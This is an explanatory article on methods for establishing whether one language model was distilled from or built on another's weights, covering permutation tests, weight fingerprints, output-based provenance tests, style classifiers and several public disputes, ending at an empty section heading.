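# Establishing whether one language model was distilled from another's outputs

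## What distillation is and what a detector has to show

Distillation means training one language model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's maker sends the teacher many prompts, keeps the answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. Most distillation is unremarkable. Leading laboratories routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges, and many teachers' answers are published as open datasets that anyone may train on. For example, *On-Policy Distillation*, an account by the AI company Thinking Machines of its own training experiments, describes training a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 400,000 published prompts with answers by QwQ-32B, a larger Alibaba model.

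Disputes arise when the provider of a closed model forbids distillation in its terms of service and a competitor appears to have done it anyway. Such distillation seems to be common. Elon Musk acknowledged at the Musk v. Altman trial that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent, and testified that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies" (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). Proof of distillation does not by itself prove a breach, however, because the student's maker may have had permission or may own the teacher.

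### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The usual conversion, the softmax, gives token i with score zᵢ the probability

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

After "The capital of France is", a good model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. To write, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training.

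Loss measures how much a given text surprises a model. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives each token:

loss = −(1/L) Σₜ log p(token t | everything before it)

where L is the number of tokens. If a model gives three successive tokens of an answer the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its loss on them is about 0.77. Supervised fine-tuning lowers that figure. The developer takes a prompt with an example answer, computes the loss on the answer, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and moves on to the next example. Once the three probabilities have risen to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the loss is about 0.13. When a teacher wrote the example answers, this is distillation.

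The adjustment is largest for tokens to which the student assigned a low probability, as Thinking Machines explains, so training changes the student most where the teacher's writing differs from its own. After training, the student assigns a higher probability to text like the teacher's and tends to write more like it. Most tests on a model's outputs depend on these changes.

The word also has an older, narrower meaning. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to match a large one's entire probability distribution and not only its top answer. In their example, an image classifier given a picture of a BMW assigns "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far tinier one, and the ratio between the two reflects how similar the classifier treats those classes as being to a BMW. To raise such small probabilities, they divided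 all the scores by a number above one, the temperature, before applying the softmax. On handwritten digits, a small network trained in the ordinary way made 146 test errors. The same network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, and the large network made 67. A small network trained to match the large one on examples with no 3s still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after they had corrected its bias against that answer.

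Competitors can seldom train on each other's full token distributions. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from a course on training language models, points out that matching distributions token by token requires teacher and student to cut text into the same tokens, which is partly why the method works well within a laboratory's own family of models. Commercial interfaces do not expose the full distributions anyway, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. Competitors therefore train on the text itself, including, where they can get it, the reasoning trace that a model writes before its final answer. Text carries less information than the full distributions, but this gives the provider little protection, because enough sampled answers approximate the teacher's distribution and the training objective comes out the same.

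In weight reuse, unlike distillation, the developer continues training from another model's weights instead of starting from random numbers. This requires a copy of the weights, which makers of open-weight models publish but which could be obtained for a closed model only through a leak or theft. Distillation requires only an account that gives access to the model's outputs. A single model can descend from two others, one in each way. DeepSeek made several of its smaller models by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on about 800,000 examples from its own DeepSeek-R1. A comparison of weights would reveal the descent from Qwen2.5 but not from DeepSeek-R1. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) therefore count two models as independent whenever their random starting weights were separate, even if one learned from the other's outputs.

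### Four claims inside one accusation

An accusation of distillation usually contains four claims:

1. Someone collected the teacher's outputs.
2. Those outputs entered the student's training.
3. They came from this teacher, and not through an intermediary.
4. They materially improved the student.

Overwhelming evidence for one of these can leave the others open. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic used account and network data to attribute the collection of Claude's answers to three Chinese laboratories, but the wording of its announcement also covers use and benefit. Over the summer, researchers objected that US claims about Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, lacked evidence, as Shen (2026) described in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. OpenAI later made its own allegation against Moonshot, which Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI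 accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

A company that collects another model's answers may not train on them. It may buy them to compare a rival's product with its own. It may also use the teacher as a grader. Some of the requests that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek were for Claude to grade answers against a rubric. A company can use grades to guide a student's training without including any of the teacher's sentences in it. A test for the teacher's wording would then find little, although many people would still call the practice distillation.

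It is hard to rule out that one model learned from another through an intermediary. A model trained on the published QwQ-32B answers has QwQ-32B as a teacher, but Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found signs that QwQ-32B had itself learned from DeepSeek-R1. They call this result preliminary. If it is right, a model could have DeepSeek's habits even if its developer never sent DeepSeek a prompt. Dates sometimes help to rule out a teacher. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that Anthropic's Fable 5 arrived too late to have had much effect as a teacher of Kimi K3.

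Benefit is the hardest of the four to establish, because it requires comparing the student with the same model trained without the teacher's data, which usually does not exist. Where researchers can make that comparison, distillation does not always help. Rawat and colleagues distilled 24 small students under controlled conditions and dropped the five that did not improve on their starting point. In commercial cases, researchers have to argue from the amount of data. Lambert judged the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek negligible for a major model. For Moonshot and MiniMax together he estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the fine-tuning set of Olmo 3, an open model he worked on. He thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training but doubted that it was crucial, since outputs from a strong teacher sometimes make a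 student worse and fine-tuning is only the start of a long process. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, likewise considers such data an efficient way to start off a reasoning model but not the main driver of Chinese progress. Sokhansanj holds that nobody yet knows how much distillation contributes, which seems correct on the public evidence.

A strong trace of the teacher in the student also doesn't prove that the student benefited. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough for Rawat and colleagues' method to pick the right teacher from four candidates. Fine-tuning sets meant to produce real gains are much larger. Lambert gives figures of about 52,000 prompts for Stanford's Alpaca in 2023 and 1.2 million for OpenThoughts 3 in 2025.

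### What the investigator has to work with

Which methods are open to an investigator depends on what the student's maker has released and on whether the teacher's provider will help.

| Available evidence | What it lets the investigator measure | Methods it permits |
|---|---|---|
| The student's text replies | Wording, mistakes, the name the model gives itself | Writing style, shared errors, some watermark tests |
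| The student's token probabilities | Its loss on any chosen text | Membership inference (judging whether a text was in the training data), further watermark tests |
| The student's weights | Every number in the model, and its probabilities too | Weight comparison, and all of the above |
| An earlier version of the student, with probabilities for both | How far later training lowered the loss on each candidate teacher's text | Comparison with the earlier version |
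| The teacher provider's records | Who asked what, when, and the exact answers | Tracing of accounts; a ready-made set of texts for membership inference |

Watermark tests have a further condition: the provider must have planted a statistical pattern in the teacher's outputs before anyone collected them.

Text replies are the easiest evidence to get and the weakest. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, used only text replies to trace student models to one of five candidate teachers. Their accuracy was clearly better than the 20% expected from guessing, but far from perfect. Their method also assumes that the true teacher is on the list. If it isn't, the method still picks the closest match among the candidates, so a ranking doesn't by itself show that the student was distilled from any of them.

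Token probabilities allow finer measurements than text. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a distilled model tends to generate more tokens with near-certain probability when answering questions from its training set than when answering new ones, a difference that isn't visible in the text. Access to the weights is even better for establishing lineage. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes weight-based methods as remarkably reliable and output-based methods as less so, because outputs vary between runs. But that advantage applies to models with copied weights, not to a student that only learned from the teacher's outputs.

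The labels for these levels are not all used consistently. "White-box" access consistently means access to the weights and internal workings, but the meaning of "black-box" varies. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to cover both generated text and output probabilities, and Rawat and colleagues apply it to a method that requires the student's probabilities. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, a short conference paper, reserve it for text alone and call access to probabilities "grey-box". Readers who see a method described as working on black-box models should check whether it needs probabilities, since many commercial services return only text.

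The investigator also needs material from the teacher. When Rawat and colleagues scored only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without its reasoning traces, their method no longer identified R1 as the teacher of any of the seven students they tested. Outside researchers usually don't have these traces for a closed model, though its provider does.

### How to read a test result

A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, the innocent explanation that the investigator keeps unless the data make it untenable. In a distillation case, this is normally that the student did not train on the teacher's outputs, but the exact wording matters. Zhu and colleagues use the null hypothesis that two models began from separate random weights, which can be true even if one was thoroughly distilled from the other.

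Suppose an investigator follows the design of Chen and Du. She trains 50 models on the teacher's reasoning traces and another 50, the clean ones, on ordinary reference answers to the same questions. She then scores all of them, and the suspect, by how well each predicts the teacher's text. One clean model scores at least as high as the suspect. The p-value is the probability of a score as high as the suspect's, or higher, if the null hypothesis is true. Chen and Du estimate it by adding one to both counts:

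p = (1 + 1) / (50 + 1) ≈ 0.04

If no clean model had reached the suspect's score, the p-value would have been 1/51, or about 0.02. That is the lowest value possible with 50 clean models, however obvious the copying.

The false positive rate describes the decision rule, not the particular suspect. Suppose the investigator calls a model distilled if it scores above a fixed threshold. If one of the 50 clean models scores above it, the false positive rate is 2%. If 40 of the 50 distilled models also score above it, the true positive rate is 80%. The likelihood ratio is then 0.80/0.02 = 40, meaning that a score above the threshold is 40 times as probable with distillation as without.

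The investigator can't get the probability that the suspect is innocent from these figures alone. She must also estimate how likely distillation was before the test. If she put it at one in ten, the odds were 1 to 9. A likelihood ratio of 40 raises them to 40 to 9, which makes the probability of distillation about 82%. If she put it at one in a hundred, because she had picked the suspect out of a hundred models with no particular reason to suspect any of them, the same ratio would give a probability of about 29%.

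In Chen and Du's experiment, which used Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the base for every student, the two groups did not overlap. This is encouraging, but with only 50 clean models, the true false positive rate could be as high as 6% at 95% confidence even if none of them is flagged. A bigger limitation is that the clean models were all trained on reference answers, and none on a different teacher's reasoning. A low p-value is therefore good evidence that a student did not learn only from reference answers, but much weaker evidence that it did not learn from some other model's reasoning, which an accused developer is quite likely to claim.

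## Comparing weights to find a copied model

Reusing a model's weights leaves much clearer traces than distilling from its outputs. A new model's weights start as random numbers, which training adjusts step by step. When a developer continues training from another model's weights, the weights seldom move far from their original values. Two models that start from separate random numbers end up with weights that don't correspond, even if they have the same design and training data.

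A language model is a stack of blocks, each containing thousands of hidden units. Each unit uses a row of incoming weights to compute one number from its input, and a column of outgoing weights to pass that number on. Reordering the units doesn't change the model's output, as long as each unit's incoming and outgoing weights move together. Random starting weights don't tie a function to any position either, so the twelfth unit in one model usually ends up with a different function from the twelfth unit in another.

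Zhu and colleagues checked this by training two seven-billion-parameter models of the open OLMo design on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They compared the two models' weights at four points in training, the last after 18 billion tokens, and got p-values between 0.64 and 0.82, which give no evidence of a relationship.

### A permutation test with small numbers

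Suppose an investigator wants to know whether model B or model C derives from model A. Each model has one layer of four hidden units, and each unit has one incoming weight.

| Unit | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| 4 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

She measures similarity by multiplying the weights in each row and adding up the products. For A and B this gives 0.72 + 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.42 = 1.40, and for A and C it gives −0.06. To find out whether 1.40 is unusually high, she puts A's four units in all 24 possible orders and recomputes the similarity with B each time. Swapping A's first two units, for example, lowers it to −0.29. No other order reaches 1.40, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04. When she does the same with C, 14 of the 24 orders, including the original, score at least −0.06, so the p-value is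 14/24, or about 0.58.

The p-value is exact because the units are symmetric. If A is unrelated to the suspect, A's training was equally likely to produce its units in any of the 24 orders, so the order it did produce has a 1 in 24 chance of scoring highest. This holds whatever data the two developers used and however the suspect was trained, so the test doesn't rely on the accused developer's account of the training. The test does require that A's training treat all units alike, as standard training methods do.

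A real layer has too many units to list every possible order. Each block of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, for example, has 14,336. Zhu and colleagues can draw random orders instead, but 99 random orders can't give a p-value below 1/100. Their faster version pairs the units of the two models one-to-one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then measures how closely the positions of the paired units agree. Between unrelated models the pairing is a random shuffle, so standard formulas give the p-value directly. Zhu and colleagues then combine the p-values from all the blocks.

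On 21 public models with the design of Llama-7B, this test picked out all 69 related pairs from the 210 possible pairs. One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model that had received 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third of what Llama 2 originally received. The p-value for Llama 2 and Llemma was still smaller than the software could represent. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2-70B. It can't establish which model came from the other, because it can't distinguish a parent and its offspring from two offspring of a third model.

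### Altered copies and weight fingerprints

Ordinary fine-tuning barely disturbs the correspondence between units, but a copier can deliberately destroy it by shuffling the hidden units afterward. This defeats the exact test without changing any of the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test, which relies on units in most current models having two rows of incoming weights, one of which acts as a gate on the other. They run the same texts through both models, pair units between the models by their gate values, pair them again by their other values, and measure how far the two pairings agree. Shuffling alters both pairings in the same way, so it doesn't affect how far they agree.

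To imitate a more determined copier, they took a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, replaced the hidden units in one block with twice as many new ones, and trained these from scratch to reproduce the old ones' output. They did this for each of the 32 blocks in turn, and the test still detected the link every time. But this more robust test no longer gives an exact p-value. Over 141 unrelated pairs, its results behaved like exact p-values, spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the two OLMo models, however, one of the four checks gave 0.027, which an investigator using the customary 5% threshold would have taken for a match.

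Pruning shrinks a model by deleting units and whole blocks, but leaves the rest recognisable. Meta has disclosed that it made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues identified which blocks of the larger model became the smaller one's 28 blocks, and found that the 8,192 units Meta kept in the first block came from all over the original 14,336. They also detected layers in StripedHyena-7B that its makers had taken from Mistral-7B and put into a different design. Merging usually means averaging the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one base model. These versions all inherit the base model's arrangement of units, so the average keeps it too.

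Other researchers reduce the weights to a fingerprint, a short list of numbers that they can compare even between models with different designs. HuRef, an early example, multiplies certain weight matrices together so that simple rearrangements of the weights cancel out, though Zhu and colleagues found other rearrangements that defeat it. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) uses a much cruder fingerprint. It computes the standard deviation of the numbers in each of the four matrices of every block's attention mechanism, which lets the model draw on earlier parts of the text. This gives four curves from the first block to the last. The method rescales the curves to a common mean and spread, then correlates them with another model's.

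Reordering the numbers in a matrix doesn't change their standard deviation, so this fingerprint survives a shuffle. It also survived fine-tuning in the known cases Yoon and colleagues checked, including Nvidia's version of Llama-3.1-70B. The curves stayed similar even after Alibaba "upcycled" its Qwen-1.8B, which means converting it into a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of its parts for each token. But the method discards nearly everything in the weights except a few dozen points per curve, and models trained in similar ways may well show similar trends from the first block to the last. Yoon and colleagues do not give a false positive rate, and they warn that the method may fail on models with fewer than a billion parameters.

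An investigator can also fingerprint a model's internal representations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads. REEF, a method published in 2025, runs the same texts through both models and builds a table for each model of how similar its representations of every two texts are. It then compares the two tables, which works even if the models have different numbers of units or store them in a different order. The REEF paper reports that the match survives fine-tuning, pruning and merging. However, the measure it uses to compare the tables became popular because it reveals similarities between networks with different random starts. An investigator would therefore have to check how high unrelated models can score.

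### Tests that use only the model's replies

When the suspect model is available only as an online service, the investigator cannot compare weights and has to work from the model's behaviour. Raw similarity of outputs is a poor guide to whether one model was built from another. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, Llama 2's token probabilities were closer to those of Amber, a separately trained model, than to those of CodeLlama, which Meta built from Llama 2.

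Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether two models agree more than unrelated models do. They send the models short random prompts with no obvious continuation and count how often the suspect's next token matches the alleged parent's, and how often it matches that of each of a set of control models. Suppose the suspect matches the alleged parent on 520 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 430. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would arise by chance about three times in 100,000. The suspect has to match the alleged parent significantly more often than it matches every control, and the threshold for significance is tightened to allow for the number of comparisons. With ten controls, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.005 instead of 0.05.

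Nikolić and colleagues tried this on over 600 models with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95% of the tester's positive verdicts were right (its precision), and it found 80 to 90% of the derived models (its recall). Precision fell as they added prompts, because a larger sample also picks up slight similarities that have nothing to do with descent. It fell much further with too few controls. With four chosen at random, it was 55% on a set of general-purpose models and below 10% on a more varied set of smaller ones. A small medical model may agree with another simply because both are medical, and only a control from the same field would reveal this. When the investigator named one suspected parent in advance, as an accuser normally would, precision came close to 100%. They did not test models whose makers were trying to avoid detection.

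The method's accuracy depends heavily on chat formatting. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) retested it on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models and measured its AUC, the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one. The AUC was 0.988 when every model received bare text, but only 0.556, barely better than chance, when each received prompts in its recommended format. For most of the models, that format wraps the user's words in a chat template, which an outsider can seldom switch off in a commercial service.

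Stemma, Zhang and colleagues' own method of July 2026, uses multiple-choice questions so that differences in wording don't affect the comparison. It requires token scores from the alleged parent, which the parent's owner has, but only text replies from the suspect. It selects 40 questions from a pool of 3,000 exam questions. The parent confidently gives the same wrong answer to each of the 40, whatever the order of the options, and an unrelated model seldom chooses that answer. The investigator then asks the suspect each question four times, with the options in a different order each time, and counts how many of the 160 replies repeat the parent's mistake.

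On the 770 pairs, Stemma had an AUC of 0.967. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, it caught 87.8% of related ones, a likelihood ratio of about 88. It did better on 1,260 pairs that included models with altered system prompts, sampling settings and retrieved documents. The 1% figure is not very secure, because it is based on only six or seven of the first benchmark's 672 unrelated pairs. The models in that benchmark also came from just five families. A copier who knew which exam the questions came from could train the suspect model to answer them differently, and Zhang and colleagues did not test that. They advise against using Stemma as the only basis for an accusation.

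Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, present a test that gives the exact p-values these two methods lack. It relies on a model's tendency to give slightly higher probabilities to texts used late in its training than to those used early. The owner of the original model takes a sample of its training texts, obtains the suspect model's probability for each, and computes the rank correlation between those probabilities and the order in which the texts were used. The test concerns a text's place in that order, whereas ordinary membership inference concerns whether the text was in the training data at all. Because developers normally shuffle their training data at random, an unrelated model can show the correlation only by chance, even if its developer used the same texts.

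The correlation is tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but with enough texts it becomes unmistakable. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models. Three of the weakest results came from small models badly damaged by fine-tuning, with losses of 4.5 to 5.6 on the original training data, compared with about 3 for their base model. One popular Pythia model also appears to be mislabelled. It was supposedly trained on a version of the data without duplicates, but it showed no detectable correlation with that version's order and matched the full version's order with a p-value around 10⁻⁶⁰.

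The main obstacle is that usually only the original model's owner has the training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that an owner who doesn't want to disclose all of it could give an outside examiner part, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The test works best with the suspect model's token probabilities, though they also obtained low p-values by estimating those probabilities from its replies. Testing was harder when they had only text that the suspect had already produced. One version needed several hundred thousand tokens, and another needed only a few hundred but required the owner to repeat the last stretch of training several times on reshuffled data.

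### Three public accusations

In May 2024 three developers, two of them Stanford students, released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Users soon noticed that its structure and code were almost the same as those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University researchers and the Beijing company ModelBest. The strongest evidence of copying was that both models could read the characters on ancient Chinese bamboo slips and made the same mistakes. MiniCPM's developers had trained it on their own unpublished scans of the slips. Distillation is an unlikely explanation, because anyone questioning MiniCPM about the slips would have needed those scans. The Llama3-V team first said it had used only MiniCPM's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. In June two of its members apologised and the team withdrew the model, which settled the matter without a formal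 test.

The accusation against Huawei in July 2025 was based on the standard-deviation curves described above. Yoon and colleagues, who belong to a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community, compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B and found an average correlation of 0.927. They concluded that Huawei had upcycled the Qwen model, although Huawei had claimed to have trained its own from scratch. Most other pairs among the twelve models compared had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7, but pairs within the Qwen family had correlations of up to 0.9, so 0.927 is less extraordinary than the comparison with unrelated families suggests. They also found close similarity in the other main weight matrices, which strengthens their case, but again they compared only standard deviations. The paper is also careless in places, giving the size of Pangu's training as 13 trillion tokens on one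 page and 15 trillion on another.

Huawei's research laboratory denied that it had built the model by further training another company's model. It acknowledged using some open-source code, which it said it had credited as the licences required. No public ruling or agreed examination followed. Both companies had published their weights, so it was possible to compare individual units, which would have given much better evidence than the curves.

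In early January 2026, the head of the South Korean company Sionic AI claimed that Solar Open 100B, a model from another South Korean company, Upstage, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. The charge was serious because Upstage had built Solar Open for a state programme to develop independent Korean models. The evidence was a similarity of about 0.99 between the two models' layer-normalisation weights, which are short lists of scaling factors that make up a tiny part of a model.

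Such a figure means very little, because these factors are mostly positive and close together. For example, the lists (1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0) have a cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists point in the same direction, of 0.99. Subtracting each list's average, which leaves only the pattern of differences, lowers it to −0.5. Upstage made much the same point, and showed its training logs and intermediate versions of the model at a public session. The accuser apologised. 안 (2026) reported in *업스테이지, 독파모 2차 '솔라 오픈2' 공개* that Upstage stayed in the programme and released a successor, Solar Open 2, as its second-round entry that July.

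In the Solar Open case, Upstage's training records did more to end the dispute than any measure of similarity. Such records are also the natural defence for a developer who trained from scratch, because they include early versions of the model whose weights are still close to random, which a developer who copied a model doesn't have.

### Distillation without copied weights

Training records of this kind would not help much against a charge of distillation. A developer can start from its own random weights, keep perfect logs, and still train on millions of a rival's answers. The student's units then don't correspond to the teacher's, so Zhu and colleagues' test should find no match. The test does match DistilGPT2 with its teacher, GPT-2, but DistilGPT2's developers built it from some of GPT-2's layers.

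The tests on replies have also mostly been designed to detect weight reuse. Stemma's benchmark includes a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on a DeepSeek model's outputs, and Zhang and colleagues count it as a relative of Mistral, whose weights it has, and not of its teacher. The training-order test might in principle detect distillation, because text written by the teacher carries a faint trace of the order in which the teacher learned. But all the derived models for which Kuditipudi and colleagues report results started from the original's weights, so their results don't show how much of that trace would reach a separately initialised student. A negative result on any of these tests is evidence against weight reuse but not against distillation.

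## Recognising a teacher by writing style

Distillation trains a student to write like its teacher, and an investigator can look for that resemblance using only text replies. She sends the same prompts to every candidate teacher and turns each answer into features, such as how often certain words or sentence patterns occur. She uses these features to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples which candidate wrote a text. She then runs the classifier on the student's replies and counts which candidate it predicts most often. The classifier is trained only on the teachers' answers, so the method works only if the differences in style between teachers carry over to their students.

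### How distinctive a model's style is

Models differ in style more than readers notice. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 replies each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. When tested on another 1,000 replies from each model, it correctly identified the source of 97.1% of them, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers were right only 60 to 70% of the time when choosing between two models, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*.

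Much of the difference between models is in their choice of ordinary words. GPT-4o favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". A classifier still identified the model with 88.9% accuracy after Sun and colleagues removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words of each reply. Its accuracy was 73.1% when they kept the headings, bold type and lists but replaced every word with "xxx".

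The differences also survive rewriting. Sun and colleagues had another language model rewrite every reply, then trained a new classifier on each set of rewritten texts. Accuracy was 91.4% after paraphrasing, 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after summarising. An investigator who doesn't know that a developer paraphrased the teacher's answers before training on them would use a classifier trained on the original answers. These figures don't show how accurate that classifier would be.

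Style classifiers also go out of date. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained several on texts from older versions of five model families, then tested them on newer versions writing about unfamiliar subjects. The score for Sun and colleagues' method fell from 99.6% to 65.3%, while the score for Ko and colleagues' own method, ATLAS, fell only to 74.3%. ATLAS adapts a separate copy of a language model to each family's writing and checks which copy assigns the text's tokens the highest probabilities, limiting how much any one token can count. An investigator should therefore collect replies from the version of the teacher that was available when the developer trained the student, though the provider may have since withdrawn that version.

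### Part-of-speech templates

Identifying a student's teacher is harder than identifying the author of a text. Wadhwa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old model, on the outputs of five open teachers: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral and Gemma2-9B. They used seven datasets covering summarisation, question answering and general instructions. For question answering, the students learned the teacher's reasoning as well as the correct answer.

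Wadhwa and colleagues first measured how similar each student's text was to each teacher's. A classifier given only the similarity score did barely better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.52 (chance is 0.5). On one set of science questions, the text from Llama3-8B's student was more similar to Llama3-70B's than to its own teacher's, both in the words used and on a neural measure of meaning. Two answers to the same question share much of their content whoever wrote them, which probably obscures the teacher's influence.

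Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, was also an unreliable way to identify the teacher. A student's writing should have relatively low perplexity under its own teacher, but Gemma2-9B, for example, assigned conspicuously high perplexities to its student's film-review summaries.

Grammatical patterns called part-of-speech templates worked better. A template is a short sequence of word classes. In "The new drug reduced severe pain in elderly patients," the first four words have the template article–adjective–noun–verb. The next template starts one word later and is adjective–noun–verb–adjective, and so on. "An early trial showed clear benefits for older adults" has exactly the same templates, although the two sentences share no words. Templates can therefore capture habits of sentence construction that persist across subjects.

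Wadhwa and colleagues took the 50 most common four-word templates in the teachers' texts and noted which ones each text contained. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, to recognise the teachers, and then applied it to the students' texts. They compared it with a classifier based on sequences of one to four actual words and with BERT, a neural language model.

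| Dataset | Kind of text | Templates | Word sequences | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-DailyMail | News summaries | 60% | 58% | 46% |
| SumPubMed | Biomedical summaries | 71% | 68% | 55% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Film-review summaries | 54% | 44% | 40% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday questions | 69% | 56% | 44% |
| OpenbookQA | Science questions | 51% | 48% | 38% |
| QuaRel | Questions on physical relationships | 59% | 50% | 35% |
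| Alpaca | General instructions | 55% | 56% | 51% |

These figures come from the paper's main results table. The body text gives different ones, such as 68% instead of 71% for templates on the biomedical summaries and 48% instead of 55% on Alpaca. The figures in the text match an appendix column for 50 test examples, while those in the table match the column for 1,000, so the table is more reliable.

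An accuracy of 55% per text, where guessing would give 20%, can be enough if the investigator pools hundreds of replies and the errors are scattered among the other candidates. If the student's habits happen to resemble the wrong candidate's more closely, pooling more replies will make the wrong answer look more certain.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, tested a template classifier on twelve public models that various groups had built by further training two small students of DeepSeek-R1. Given ten candidate teachers, the classifier correctly identified R1 as the teacher of nine of the twelve models when the prompts were mathematical, but of only one when they were conversational. Adding more conversational prompts didn't help.

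Their own method, SCOUT, also counts templates, but it averages them over all of a candidate's replies and drops those that every candidate uses about equally. It then corrects for candidates whose generic style resembles everyone's. Suppose a student is at a distance of 0.30 from candidate A and 0.35 from candidate B, while the other candidates are on average 0.31 from A and 0.50 from B. The student is closer to A, but only its closeness to B is unusual. Dividing each difference from the average by a typical spread of 0.05 gives scores of −0.2 for A and −3 for B, so SCOUT picks B. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve models on both kinds of prompt. It did not pick R1 for either of the two Qwen models from which DeepSeek had made the students.

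Some of the patterns that distinguish the candidates are superficial. Jang and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B's most characteristic templates in mathematics all came from headings such as "## Step 2:", and Qwen-3-8B's from phrases beginning "let me". Llama-3-70B wrote "I hope it is correct" in 140 of 200 replies. A developer could delete such phrases from the training data with a simple search. Jang and colleagues leave to future work any tests against developers who try to evade detection.

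### When the real teacher is not on the list

An ordinary classifier divides 100% of the probability among its candidate teachers, even when the real teacher is not one of them. This closed-set problem can lead it to assign very high probability to the wrong teacher.

A classifier can attribute a model's replies to another model that wasn't its teacher. Sun and colleagues showed this by leaving out one model at a time from a set of six, the five above and Microsoft's Phi-4. With ChatGPT left out, the classifier attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's replies to Phi-4. ChatGPT can't have been distilled from Phi-4, because OpenAI released GPT-4o months before Microsoft released Phi-4. With Grok left out, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's replies to ChatGPT, but that figure alone isn't strong evidence that Grok was distilled from ChatGPT.

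The remedy is to let the method name no teacher. Jang and colleagues tested this on two groups of 19 small students, one trained on mathematics and the other on conversation, with a pool of four candidate teachers. A method could name the best candidate only if it beat the second-best by a minimum gap. When the real teacher was removed from the pool, the template classifier still named a teacher for 11 of the 19 mathematics students, but for none of the conversation students. SCOUT named none in either group, and when the real teacher was present, it correctly identified the teacher of 18 mathematics students and 15 conversation students. With no errors in 19 students, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 15%, at 95% confidence. SCOUT was also much less accurate when the pool contained close relatives of the real teacher, such as successive releases of one model.

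ATLAS rejects a text, leaving it unattributed, if none of its adapted copies predicts the text better than the unadapted model. Ko and colleagues tested this with GPT, Claude and Gemini as the candidate teachers. ATLAS rejected 68.2% of the texts from Falcon3-7B and 74.6% of those from Granite-3.0-8B, two models with no reported distillation from the three families. For six students with known teachers, it rejected between 0.6% and 30.2% of the texts. The gap is encouraging, but two comparison models are too few to establish a false positive rate.

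### DeepSeek-R1 and the family trees

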